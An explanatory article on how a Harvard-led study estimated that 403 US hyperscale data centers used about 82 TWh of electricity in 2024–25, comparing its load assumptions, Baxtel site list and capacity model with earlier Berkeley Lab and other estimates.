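# How a Harvard-led study estimated the electricity use of 403 US hyperscale data centers

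## What the study estimated and the quantities behind it

In a paper published in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026, a Harvard-led team estimated that 403 of the largest data centers in the United States used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity from May 2024 to April 2025. The team's central estimate is about 82 TWh, or 1.8% of all US electricity, with a range of 1.5% to 2.2%. No operator supplied meter readings, so the researchers used information available to outsiders about the buildings and assumed how hard the buildings were running. The uncertainty in that assumption accounts for the entire range.

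Missouri uses roughly 82 TWh of electricity in a year, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*. In *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, Francesca Dominici (2026), one of the study's authors, compares the upper estimate with Indiana, Michigan and Tennessee, a fair match because each of those states uses around 100 TWh. These figures cover the year that ended in April 2025. Operators have built a good deal since then, and the lead author, Gianluca Guidi, warned that consumption "could already be substantially larger now in 2026" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*).

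### From bitcoin mines to hyperscale sites

Guidi is a data scientist at Harvard's T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Dominici is a professor of biostatistics there. According to Harvard Magazine's *Where Should Data Centers Go?*, she has spent her career studying how air pollution affects health. Falco Bargagli-Stoffi, the last author on the team's June 2026 preprint, has posts at Harvard and UCLA. Their co-authors include one from the mapping company Esri and one from Baxtel, the commercial data provider that supplied the team's starting list of sites.

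A study of electricity demand is slightly unusual for a school of public health. Dominici traces it to 2023, when a *New York Times* investigation of air pollution from cryptocurrency mining caught her lab's attention. Her group usually traces pollution back to its source, an approach well suited to bitcoin mines, which are buildings full of computers supplied by power plants. The group then published a paper on mining, which Dominici dates to 2024 but the team's later reference list places in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The AI boom raised the same question about far more buildings. In a first attempt to answer it, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) covered 2,132 US data centers of every kind.

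The new study is narrower, covering only the largest data centers. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) set out its method in their June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, five months before the journal version. The two versions have matching electricity totals but different emissions totals. They give two reasons for the study's focus. The largest sites are easier to see and follow well-documented designs, so estimates about them should be more reliable. These sites also matter more every year. Companies' in-house data centers used more than 60% of US server electricity in 2014 but close to 10% in 2023, because so much work had moved to the large cloud operators. The team excluded cryptocurrency mines because other research, including its own, had already covered them.

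### What counts as hyperscale, and how much of it is AI

"Hyperscale" has no official threshold. The preprint's working definition has three parts. A large cloud or internet company must run the site, or a colocation firm (a landlord that rents out space and power for other people's servers) must run it for such companies at scale. The site's electrical capacity must be in the tens of megawatts. And the building or campus must have the large repeated modules typical of hyperscale sites, visible in aerial images.

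Floor area is not one of the tests. Guidi and colleagues explain that newer sites built for AI can fit much more power into the same space than older cloud sites, and their state averages support this. The two Wyoming sites average about the same floor area as the 142 in Virginia, some 18,000 square meters, but the team's estimate of electricity use per site is about four times as high in Wyoming. The median building in the sample is about 20,000 square meters, or nearly four American football fields.

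These sites train and run AI models, but they also host ordinary cloud computing, such as other companies' websites, databases and business software. The data therefore do not fully support the label "AI data centers," which Shah (2026) applied to all of them in *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin*. Operators do not publish what mix of work each site does, and the team says it cannot separate AI from the rest. It also notes that, on the public evidence, relatively few sites were specialized for AI at the time. A United Nations University report that PBS covered put AI at about 20% of data centers' energy use, rising to 40% by 2030, but that share is for data centers in general, and nobody knows whether it holds for these 403. The 82 TWh is an estimate of the sites' total electricity use, including their non-AI work.

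### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the total amount it uses over a period of time. A space heater labeled 1.5 kilowatts (kW) draws that much power at its highest setting, so in ten hours it uses 15 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. Households pay for kilowatt-hours, so the cost of using the heater over a winter depends on how much it runs as well as the power on its label.

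Data center electricity is measured the same way, but in larger units. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and a site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a million make a terawatt-hour. The equivalent of the figure on the label is the *facility power capacity*, the most electricity that the site's equipment can deliver at one moment. Among the 403 sites, the average capacity is 39.9 MW and the median is 36 MW.

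That capacity covers the whole site, but only some of the power reaches the computers. Engineers call that part the *IT load*. The rest is used for cooling or lost in the electrical equipment on the way to the computers. Servers need cooling because nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat. The standard measure of this overhead is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by its IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and losses account for another 20 units of electricity for every 100 that reach the computers.

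Power usage effectiveness (PUE) depends heavily on climate. For a side calculation, Guidi and colleagues used regional averages from earlier modeling by Nuoa Lei and Eric Masanet, which range from 1.18 in the mild marine climate of the West Coast to 1.42 in hot, humid Texas.

Suppose a site has 36 MW of facility capacity and a PUE of 1.2. At full load, it can supply 30 MW to its computers. Someone who mistook the 36 MW for IT capacity would multiply it by 1.2 to add overhead and get about 43 MW, overstating the site's capacity by a fifth. The team's main estimate avoids this error because it uses a single capacity figure for each building and doesn't separate IT load from overhead. The team had no IT load or PUE for individual sites.

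### Why a site rarely draws its full capacity

The sites' total electricity use is hard to calculate from their capacity because none of them is likely to run at its limit all year. Designers size the electrical equipment for the worst case they expect, including the hottest weather, when the cooling has to work hardest, but most hours of the year are milder. They add a safety margin, which each company chooses for itself. They also leave room for servers that the operator plans to install later, so a half-filled building can have the same capacity as a full one.

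Electricity use also depends on how busy the servers are. An idle server still draws roughly a third of its maximum power, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures the team cites, so a quiet site's use stays well above zero. Cooling demand changes with the weather, even when the computing load is constant.

The team folds all of this into one number, the *facility-load coefficient*, or *u*: the average share of its capacity that a site draws over a year. A site with *u* = 1 would run at its limit around the clock. The calculation for each site is then a single line, with 8,760 for the hours in a year:

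annual electricity use (MWh) = facility power capacity (MW) × 8,760 × *u*

Take the average site, at 39.9 MW. Running at full capacity all year, it would use about 350 GWh. With *u* at 0.58, the value in the central scenario, it uses about 203 GWh. Multiply by 403 sites and the total is 82 TWh, which is the headline figure. (The preprint's supplement gives the *median* site as 209 GWh, and that number doesn't fit. A 36 MW site at 0.58 comes to about 183 GWh. To get 209 one needs a coefficient of 0.663, which the team uses in one of its higher scenarios, so this looks like a number that nobody updated when the central case changed.)

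The estimated total depends heavily on *u*. Together the 403 sites have about 16,000 MW of capacity, and would use about 141 TWh a year if they ran at full capacity all the time. Each increase of 0.01 in *u* therefore adds about 1.4 TWh. The team's four scenarios use values from 0.48 to 0.70. The lowest and highest totals differ by about 31 TWh, which is more than the central estimate for all the Virginia sites combined.

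Capacity is the easier of the two unknowns in that line to find. It sometimes appears in news reports or in what a company tells a data provider, and an analyst who knows a building's size can make a reasonable guess. Average load is harder to infer from outside, since a satellite image of a site running at 50% looks much like one of the same site at 70%. The operator and its utility know the figure, but operators rarely publish it and, as Dominici points out, rules seldom require them to. The researchers state in the preprint that they chose the central value of 0.58 because it agrees with engineering models, and they do not present it as a measurement of any site.

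### Where the electricity goes

The 142 sites in Virginia use about 21 TWh, a quarter of the total for all 403 sites and the most of any state. Oregon, Ohio and Iowa come next, and the four states together account for more than half of the total. The table gives central-scenario figures from Guidi and colleagues, and the state totals match those Dominici reports for the published paper.

| State | Sites | Electricity (TWh a year) | Average per site (TWh) |
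|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 142 | 21 | 0.15 |
| Oregon | 56 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Ohio | 38 | 9 | 0.23 |
| Iowa | 26 | 7 | 0.27 |

Virginia leads because it has so many sites. It has 35% of the total but uses only 26% of the electricity, because its average site is smaller than those in the other three states.

State lines matter less to the grid than the territories of *balancing authorities*, the bodies that keep electricity supply and demand matched, moment by moment, within a region. The largest in this study is PJM, whose territory includes the data centers of both Virginia and Ohio. About 37.5 TWh of the central estimate, close to half, falls within PJM. The team assigned every site to its balancing authority mainly to estimate emissions, since the region determines which power plants supply the site. The assignment makes almost no difference to the electricity total.

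Unlike the national total, the state shares barely change between scenarios. The team applies the same coefficient to every site, so raising it from 0.48 to 0.70 increases the estimates for Virginia and Iowa in the same proportion, and Virginia's share stays at a quarter. The state shares may therefore be less certain than they look. If Virginia's older cloud buildings run at a lower fraction of capacity than newer sites elsewhere, its true share is smaller than a quarter, and none of the study's scenarios would show this.

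## How US data center electricity was estimated before this study

Congress asked for an up-to-date estimate of data center electricity use in the Energy Act of 2020, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center in California, produced it. The lab's researchers count servers using market research firms' data on manufacturers' shipments, so they can reach a national total without knowing the capacity of any particular building. The Harvard team's method, which starts from a list of sites, has a shorter history. Both methods require an assumption about how hard the equipment is working.

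### Counting servers

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) based the server count in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* on yearly shipment figures from the research firm IDC. They estimated how many servers were in use by adding up shipments over an average server lifetime, which they assumed was 4.4 years up to 2019 and rose to 5.7 years by 2023. This gave 14 million US servers in 2014 and 21 million at the end of 2020.

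Next they needed the power that each kind of server draws, averaged over a year. The rating on the specification sheet is too high for this, because it assumes that every component is running flat out at the same moment. The lab averages two states instead:

average power = (operating power × share of time operating) + (idle power × share of time idle)

For an ordinary two-processor server in 2023, the lab put operating power at 600 watts and idle power at 36% of that. If the server is busy half the time, which is about what the lab assumed for hyperscale sites, it averages 408 watts and uses 3.6 MWh in a year. Cooling and power losses raise the total to about 5 MWh at the 2023 national average PUE of 1.4. The researchers repeated this calculation for each type of server and added the electricity used by storage drives and network switches.

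The lab estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, up from 76 TWh in 2018. Servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, used under 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023, not counting cooling. For 2028, the lab projected that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. The range is wide because nobody knew how many GPUs would ship, how heavily operators would use them or how they would cool them.

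A shipment record shows that a server was sold in the United States, but not which building it went to. After estimating the national total, the lab assembled a dataset of more than 3,000 data centers and spread the servers across them by type of site, because PUE depends on the local climate and emissions depend on the local grid. This let the lab rank Virginia first for electricity demand, ahead of California and Texas. These estimates are shares of a national total, though, and the shipment data wouldn't show whether one site ran twice as hard as its neighbor.

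Shehabi and colleagues also assumed an even split of GPU servers between hyperscale and large colocation sites, so their model can't show how much AI computing happens in hyperscale buildings.

Nor does counting servers avoid the problem of average load. The 2024 report assumed that AI servers answering users' requests, a job called inference, were busy 40% of the time. Industry experts later told the lab that the true figure was probably much lower, because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and many of them sit idle the rest of the day. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, therefore used lower values, reaching 20% in 2030. Take a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, rated at 10.2 kW. Under the 2024 report's other settings, going from 40% to 20% cuts its average draw from 4.1 kW to 3.1 kW, a quarter less electricity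 from the same machine. The lab had almost no measurements to support either number. (The Harvard team later used the lab's parameters to derive 0.663, one of its higher load coefficients.)

The lab has also had to revise its figures for past years. The table compares three editions of its work, starting with the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016). All figures are in TWh.

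| Year | 2016 report | 2024 report | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 70 | about 60 | not covered |
| 2018 | about 70 (projected) | 76 | slightly lower |
| 2023 | not covered | 176 | about 168 |
| 2024 | not covered | a range | 192 |
| 2028 | not covered | 325–580 | 464 |
| 2030 | not covered | not covered | 649 (521–843) |

The 168 TWh figure for 2023 follows from the 14% growth that Smith and colleagues report between 2023 and 2024. They lowered their estimates for recent years mainly because IDC had reduced its count of GPUs shipped and because of the new inference assumptions. The 2014 figure fell partly because the lab had overestimated the share of servers already at hyperscale sites that year, which it has since revised from 24% to 8%.

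Revisions of this size are understandable for a method that depends on commercial sales data, but they limit how precisely anyone can check another estimate against it. The forecasts are even less certain. Between the two latest editions, IDC cut some of its projections of AI chip shipments for 2030 by as much as half, even as its revenue projections rose, because it now expects fewer but more powerful chips. In the 2026 update, the largest single change to the 2030 total comes from assuming higher idle power and workload for inference servers, which adds 133 TWh without increasing the number of servers.

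### The flat decade

US data center electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. It then nearly stopped growing and stayed at about 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016, even though people were doing far more online.

Much of the explanation is that companies moved their computing out of their own server rooms and into large shared data centers. Shehabi and colleagues assume that servers in companies' own rooms averaged 11% of their maximum workload in 2014, compared with 45% in hyperscale sites. An idle server in 2014 drew about half its maximum power, so a lightly used one wasted most of its electricity. By the lab's formula, four identical servers each running at 11% together draw about 2.3 times the maximum power of one server. A single server running at 45% can do the same work and draws about 0.7 times its maximum, less than a third as much.

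Servers also used less power when idle, newer processors did more computing per watt, and the large sites had more efficient cooling. The national average PUE fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023. The number of servers shipped in the United States hardly changed from the mid-2000s to 2016.

Simple estimates of data center electricity use usually took a figure for some base year and scaled it up with a measure of demand, such as internet traffic, after subtracting a rough allowance for efficiency. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) criticized these "oft-cited yet simplistic analyses" in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* and instead built a detailed equipment model of the world's data centers. They estimated that data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although computing work had risen by nearly 550%. If electricity use had grown in step with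 computing work, the 2018 total would have been about 1,250 TWh, six times their estimate.

That argument was good for the 2010s, but extending the flat trend was no safer than extending the rising one. The main scenario in the 2016 report kept US consumption level until 2020, and others had it falling. Data centers then installed AI servers in large numbers, and the lab's later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are above all of those scenarios. The report also contains a small error in the other direction, an overestimate of the power of the largest servers. Its researchers extended a trend measured from 2000 to 2007 at 7% a year, reaching 20 kW per server in 2020. The lab now uses 10 kW, in line with the most powerful servers on sale.

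### Working up from floor space

Siddik, Shehabi and Marston (2021), in *The environmental footprint of data centers in the United States*, wanted to know which rivers and power plants data centers depend on, so a national total was no use to them. They needed locations. For large sites they took these from commercial directories, one of them run by Baxtel, the company that later supplied the Harvard team. They then estimated each site's electricity from its size:

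electricity = floor area × computing power per unit of floor area × PUE

The power per square foot was a standard value for each type of data center, so two hyperscale buildings of the same size had the same estimated computing load, even if one held more equipment.

Siddik and colleagues knew that floor space could be misleading, because directories may overstate a site's capacity, listings don't always separate the whole building from the part that holds servers, and some racks are empty. To correct for this, they scaled their server counts to match the 2018 national counts from Masanet and colleagues. This was sensible, but it made their total largely dependent on that earlier model, so it isn't an independent check on the server-stock method. Floor space determined how the electricity was divided among the large sites.

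For 2018 they attributed 22.85 TWh to hyperscale sites, 22.4 TWh to colocation sites and 26.9 TWh to companies' own data centers. The total, about 72 TWh, is close to Berkeley Lab's later estimate of 76 TWh for the same year, which is expected because the models are related.

In their June 2026 preprint, Guidi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Siddik and colleagues for hyperscale emissions of 10.5 million tons. But that paper's rate for hyperscale sites, 0.44 tons of CO2-equivalent per MWh, works out to about 10.05 million tons. Only the lower figure makes emissions from the three types of site add up to roughly the paper's total of 31.5 million tons. A dropped zero seems the most likely explanation, and the difference has little effect on the comparison with later years.

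Guidi and colleagues compare their central estimate of electricity use with the 22.85 TWh that Siddik and colleagues reported for 2018. Theirs is about 3.6 times as large, which they read as a sign that hyperscale sites have been displacing smaller ones. Most of the rise is probably real, given the growth in AI servers since 2018. But some of it may come from a change in what was counted, because the Harvard definition of hyperscale includes colocation sites that serve the big cloud companies, while Siddik and colleagues counted colocation separately. On the other hand, the 403 sites aren't all the hyperscale sites in the country, which would make the ratio too low.

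The 2021 paper did show convincingly that location affects a data center's emissions. Siddik and colleagues placed a hypothetical one-megawatt data center in each of 2,110 river subbasins and found that its emissions ranged from 0.02 to 1 ton per MWh, depending on the power plants that supplied it. The Harvard team adopted this site-by-site approach and also checked its sites against satellite images, which, as far as it could tell, Siddik and colleagues had not done.

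### The 2024 preprint

Guidi and colleagues' 2024 preprint covers September 2023 to August 2024. They bought a list from Baxtel that gave the location and type of all 2,132 sites and the power capacity of 1,795 of them, so for 84% of the sites they did not have to estimate power capacity from floor space.

The other 337 had no listed capacity, so the team estimated it with a statistical model trained on sites with known capacity. The model was a set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The team combined floor areas from Baxtel, other directories and the building outlines in OpenStreetMap, a free online map. Floor area was by far the most useful predictor, followed by whether a site was hyperscale. The model explained about 77% of the variation in capacity, and its predictions were a little low on average.

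The team estimated electricity use from capacity by assuming that every site, from small server rooms to giant campuses, drew 75% of its capacity on average. This percentage, called "uptime" in the preprint, is the same quantity as *u* in the later study. The researchers listed this assumption first among their limitations and said that a better model would use a separate value for each site.

The Harvard team's total was 192.64 TWh, about 4.6% of US electricity, including 52 TWh in Virginia. The team noted that its total was slightly below the International Energy Agency's 200 TWh for 2022. It is even closer to the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues at Berkeley have since published for 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Harvard list covered 78% of the data centers the team believed to exist, while the Berkeley figure covers all of them. With the same sites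 and capacities, a coefficient of 0.58 would give only 149 TWh. An overestimate of load could have made up for the missing sites, and the preprint does not rule this out.

The emissions estimates, however, did not agree. The preprint attributed 105.59 million tons of CO2-equivalent to the 2,132 sites, or 548 grams per kWh, which is 48% above the US average. Shehabi and colleagues estimated 61 million tons for 2023, or about 340 grams per kWh, slightly below the average. The two teams' electricity totals differ by less than a tenth, so nearly all of the gap comes from how they matched data centers with power plants. Guidi and colleagues assumed that a site draws on every plant in its balancing authority in proportion to the plant's generation. They had usable data for 3,318 of nearly 12,000 plants, but expected the missing plants to matter little because most are small. Berkeley Lab also tracked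 the electricity that balancing authorities trade with one another.

By early 2026 the team had narrowed its work to hyperscale sites. These sites are more uniform, so a single load coefficient is easier to defend. Their median capacity was 36 MW, compared with 4.5 MW for sites on the 2024 list. The team also had far fewer sites to check, 403 instead of 2,132, though the hyperscale sites have more than half as much total capacity as those on the 2024 list.

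Unlike the team's 2024 preprint, this study doesn't estimate the national total. Its central estimate is 82 TWh, compared with 193 TWh in the preprint, but the studies measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that consumption fell. About 44 TWh of the 111 TWh difference comes from lowering the coefficient from 0.75 to 0.58, and most of the rest comes from leaving out the smaller sites. The studies also cover different twelve-month periods. The team hasn't published a new figure for all US data centers, so Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh is the better number to use for 2024.

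Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) have since applied the site-by-site method to the whole country in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, using a commercial list of 5,105 existing and planned campuses. Their working paper shows two weaknesses of such lists. About half of the entries had no capacity figure, so the researchers filled the gaps with averages, mostly for the same state and year. The list also includes projects that companies have announced but may never build. If companies built every project, US data centers would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, more than three times Berkeley Lab's central projection. The researchers treat this total as an outer bound.

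For 2025 they estimated 230 TWh, assuming that sites draw 67% of their capacity. This is close to the roughly 234 TWh implied by Smith and colleagues' growth rate, which they derived from server shipments. For 2023, the same assumption gives 3.8% of US electricity, below the 4.4% in Berkeley Lab's 2024 report. To match the report's figure, sites would have had to draw about 77% of their capacity.

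## How 675 listed sites became 403 measured facilities

Guidi and colleagues started with a commercial list from Baxtel of 675 US hyperscale data centers, which gave each site's operator, address and map coordinates. It included power capacity for only 397 of the sites and floor area for only 392. The final sample has 403 sites, all in the contiguous United States.

The team had enough data to measure 403 sites, but more exist. Even the 675 listed sites are only those that one company had found and labeled as hyperscale, and there is no official register to compare the list with.

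### Baxtel's list and the definition of hyperscale

Eric Bell, a veteran of the network and data center industries, founded Baxtel in 2015 as a hobby project to improve his coding. The company now sells advertising, consulting and data, and invites users to send news and corrections. Bell is the hyperscale study's co-author from Baxtel, and he also co-authored the 2024 preprint by Guidi and colleagues.

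Baxtel had capacity figures for only 59% of the 675 hyperscale sites, compared with 84% of the sites on the 2024 list, which covered data centers in general. This is probably because colocation firms advertise their capacity to find tenants, while companies that build for their own use have no reason to.

Baxtel's labels came first, and the team seems to have added its own three tests late (a big cloud operator or a colocation firm serving such companies, a capacity in the tens of megawatts, and large modular buildings). *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a draft that has been on a Harvard website since February, already has 403 sites, with the same counts for Virginia, Oregon and Ohio. But its opening pages describe them only as facilities with an average capacity of 40 MW. The tests therefore look more like a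 description of an existing sample than the filter that produced it.

These criteria would be hard to apply strictly. "Tens of megawatts" has no stated minimum, and on the February draft's map, a quarter of the sites are shown at about 21 MW or less. Checking whether a colocation building serves the big cloud companies requires knowing its tenants, and Baxtel tells prospective customers that it doesn't track them.

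### From an address to a building

Guidi and colleagues next located the building at each address. Ordinary mapping software often places an address on the street outside, which doesn't help in measuring a roof, so they used a method that places each point on the roof or at the center of the plot of land.

They then laid these points over the more than 64 million US building outlines in OpenStreetMap. If a point fell inside an outline, they treated the outlined building as the data center and calculated its area. They accounted for the Earth's curvature because a flat map stretches some areas more than others.

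Next, reviewers examined each site in high-resolution satellite and aerial images from the mapping company Esri. They looked for large, uniform buildings, groups of buildings of similar size, and visible electrical equipment, which make hyperscale sites fairly recognizable from the air. They kept a site if its address, outline and images were all consistent with a hyperscale data center. Otherwise, they excluded it or marked it as unresolved.

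If Baxtel listed a floor area for a site, the team used that instead of the area measured from the building's outline, because they considered Baxtel's figures more accurate and up to date. The two figures may not be comparable, because an outline shows only how much ground a building covers, and a two-story data center has twice that much floor area. Guidi and colleagues mention no correction for this.

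Campuses pose a similar problem, because the team matched each address to a single outline, but one address can stand for several buildings. The two Wyoming sites use far more electricity per site than Virginia's, although their average floor area is the same. Based on the state averages, the Virginia sites have about 29 MW each, or 1.6 kilowatts per square meter, and the Wyoming sites about 120 MW each, or 6.7 kilowatts per square meter. The Wyoming buildings may hold much denser equipment, as new AI sites do. But the figures would look the same if Baxtel had listed a whole campus's capacity and the team had matched it to one building.

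Errors in floor area have very little effect on the electricity total, because the total depends on capacity. They matter mainly for the six sites where the team estimated capacity from floor area, and for the team's check that the capacities are plausible.

### What the images were for

According to the June preprint, the team already had a list of names and addresses when it turned to satellite images, which it used to confirm that each address led to a plausible building. Press coverage has tended to give the images a bigger role. Edwards, for example, wrote in *Newsweek* that the researchers identified the 403 data centers "using satellite imagery," which suggests that they found the sites by searching images of the country.

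Part of the confusion comes from Dominici's own account. She explains that no public, authoritative list of hyperscale data centers exists, then writes: "So we went looking from above." She says the team "built our own inventory" and checked every site against satellite imagery. This checking is consistent with the preprint, and the team did enough work on the inventory for her to call it their own. But her description of this stage leaves out the commercial list, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the search began with the images.

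The published paper probably used the same procedure as the preprint. Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026), a local news report on the published version, says the researchers started with a commercial dataset, whose license barred them from naming sites, and then spent hours on satellite images and building outlines. It quotes Guidi on the "extensive reconstruction process" they needed just to learn where the infrastructure is and how large it is.

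The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI data centers, makes more use of satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts discover sites through satellite imagery, news reports and earlier research. They then study the images together with permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate how much power the computers can draw. In the Harvard study, the images contributed at most a floor area to the capacity estimates, and the team needed floor area for only six sites.

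### How 272 sites dropped out

Guidi and colleagues suggest several reasons why they couldn't measure every site on the list. Some addresses have no rooftop or land-parcel point, or an outdated one, and the images can be old too. An address may lead to another building on the campus, such as an office. Companies are also building data centers so quickly that new ones may not be on the maps yet. The team used the OpenStreetMap release of 29 March 2024, a month before the study period began, so it lacks anything volunteers mapped during the following year.

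Several of these problems would affect new buildings most, so there is no reason to assume that the 272 missing sites resemble the 403.

The team doesn't report how many sites it lost for each reason, but the counts suggest that gaps in Baxtel's records caused many of the exclusions. Of the 675 listed sites, 397 had a capacity figure, and 397 of the 403 sites in the final sample also had one. If these are the same sites, the sample kept every site with a listed capacity but only six of the 278 without one. Old photographs and bad addresses would be unlikely to produce that split.

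A simpler rule would explain the numbers, namely that the sample includes every site for which Baxtel supplied a capacity, a floor area or both. Under that rule, 386 sites have both figures, 11 have only a capacity and six have only a floor area, for a total of 403. Two details in the preprint fit. Guidi and colleagues filled in missing floor areas for "a small subset" of sites with the regional average, which they would not have needed to do if they had measured all 403. Their comparison of power per square meter, which requires both figures, covers 387 sites, one more than the rule predicts.

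This is an inference, and it conflicts with the team's statement that it obtained floor areas for all 403 sites. If it is right, the image check removed few or none of the sites that Baxtel had documented. That could be because Baxtel's addresses are very good or because the check was lenient, and it is hard to tell which without a count of failures.

### Estimating six capacities

Six of the 403 sites had a known floor area but no known capacity. To estimate the missing capacities, the team trained a gradient-boosted tree model, the same type it had used in 2024, on the other 397 sites. The model predicted capacity from each site's floor area, climate and balancing authority.

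The first decision tree groups sites using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area is above some threshold or whether the site is in PJM. Its prediction for a site is the average capacity of the sites in the same group whose capacity is known, and the later trees correct its errors. The inputs include climate, which affects how much cooling equipment a site needs, and the balancing authority, which is a proxy for regional differences in how companies build.

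To find out how well such a model works, researchers hide some of the known sites from it and compare its predictions with the real values. The usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

A model that predicts every capacity perfectly scores 1. One that does no better than guessing the average capacity for every site scores 0.

Guidi and colleagues first withheld a random 15% of the sites, about 60, from the training data, and the model scored 0.807. That was a lucky draw, since the average over repeated tests with other random draws was only 0.491. They also withheld every site in a state, a balancing authority or a climate category at once. Data centers cluster together, so a randomly withheld site often has a close neighbor in the training data, and withholding a whole region removes that help. The table shows their results,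 with the average error in megawatts.

| Sites hidden from the model | R² | Average error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 15%, one draw | 0.807 | 8.1 |
| Random 15%, repeated draws | 0.491 | 10.4 |
| Whole states | 0.609 | 11.8 |
| Whole balancing authorities | 0.667 | 12.3 |
| Whole climate categories | 0.279 | 13.5 |

R² is higher when whole states or balancing authorities are hidden than in the repeated random draws, though one would expect the model to do worse on unseen regions. Guidi and colleagues offer two explanations: capacities vary less within a region, and random draws put neighboring sites on both sides of the split. Neither works, because both effects should make R² lower for hidden regions than for random draws. If the hidden sites vary less, the same errors give a lower R², and having neighbors in the training data should help the model on random draws.

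A few very large sites are a more likely cause. R² squares the errors, so one large error among 60 sites can sharply lower the score. The unsquared average errors rise as expected, from 10.4 MW for repeated random draws to 13.5 MW for whole climates.

The team presents 0.807 only as an illustration and treats 0.279 as the better guide to sites in places the model has never seen. That is perhaps more cautious than necessary, since 0.491 is probably a better guide if the six sites are in the same parts of the country as the rest. The model is rough either way. An average error of 10 MW is a quarter of the average site's capacity, and the model's predictions for five test sites in the Bonneville Power Administration's region, in the Pacific Northwest, were about 12 MW too high on average.

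The model's accuracy has little effect on this study's total, though. When Guidi and colleagues recalculated the central scenario without the six sites, the total fell from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh, or about 1%, which implies that the six average roughly 26 MW each. If the model had overestimated every one of them by 13.5 MW, its average error in the hardest test, the national total would be too high by about 0.4 TWh. That is less than a third of the effect of changing the load coefficient by 0.01.

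About 99% of the 82 TWh comes from sites whose capacity the team took directly from Baxtel. Machine learning accounts for at most about 1%, although the supplement's section on estimating capacity runs to about 13 pages.

### How reliable are the other 397 capacities?

According to Guidi and colleagues, Baxtel's database draws on news reports, satellite imagery, direct contact with operators, and site audits from some of the largest interconnection companies, which connect networks inside data centers. They write that Baxtel's researchers verify all information before adding it. Baxtel similarly says on its sales page that it checks each facility individually, using public filings, information from operators, and its own research.

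This is a sensible way to compile a directory, but it doesn't show where any particular number came from. A capacity confirmed by the operator would look the same in the team's data as one taken from a news story about the building's announcement. Baxtel also advertises current and planned capacity for "every tracked site" on its sales page, but 278 of the 675 hyperscale records the team received listed no capacity. The page is undated, so Baxtel may have filled some of the gaps since the team received the data.

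The team checked the buildings, which doesn't establish whether Baxtel's capacity figures are accurate. An image can confirm that a data center stands at an address, and perhaps that it has a substation, but not whether its capacity is 30 MW or 40 MW. Guidi and colleagues report no comparison of Baxtel's capacities with permits, utility records or another company's data.

With Bell as a co-author, the team could ask someone who knew how Baxtel had compiled its records, which outside users of commercial data often can't do. But Bell also founded Baxtel, and its numbers were the ones that most needed an independent check. The authors declare no competing interests, although Baxtel sells this kind of data and names Harvard among its clients. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, but readers should know about them.

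The team may have misinterpreted some of Baxtel's capacity figures. It treats them as the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses, and argues that industry datasets commonly report capacity this way. But Wood Mackenzie's *Data center dataset schema and definitions* has separate fields for a site's total utility capacity and its IT capacity, and SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial dataset of more than 5,000 sites, tracks IT capacity. If some of Baxtel's sources gave IT capacity, the team's estimates for those sites are too low.

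Timing could make the estimates too high. Operators often open a large site in stages, and an announcement may give its planned final capacity. Baxtel lists current and planned capacity separately, and the team used the current figure, which should avoid the largest errors. But the calculation applies one capacity to each site for all 8,760 hours of the year. If a building opened in January 2025, its estimate would include eight months of electricity that the building never used.

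The main evidence that the capacities are about right is *power density*, a site's capacity divided by its floor area. Guidi and colleagues found an average of about 1,600 watts per square meter. They compare this with a Goldman Sachs figure of 1,743, which the bank expected to rise to 1,895 by 2027. They say their average also falls within the ranges in other industry and academic sources. This makes a gross error unlikely. If Baxtel's capacities were typically three times too high, for instance, the true density would be about 530 watts per square meter, less than a third of the Goldman Sachs figure.

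The check can't detect smaller errors because power density varies so much between real buildings. The middle half of the sites range from 1,110 to 2,140 watts per square meter, almost a factor of two. If all of Baxtel's figures were IT capacity and the true totals were 25% higher, the average density would be about 2,000, which would still look normal. The check may also be circular. Baxtel promises "no aggregated estimates," but an analyst could still have estimated a single site's capacity from its size, and any capacity estimated that way would pass a test based on floor area almost automatically.

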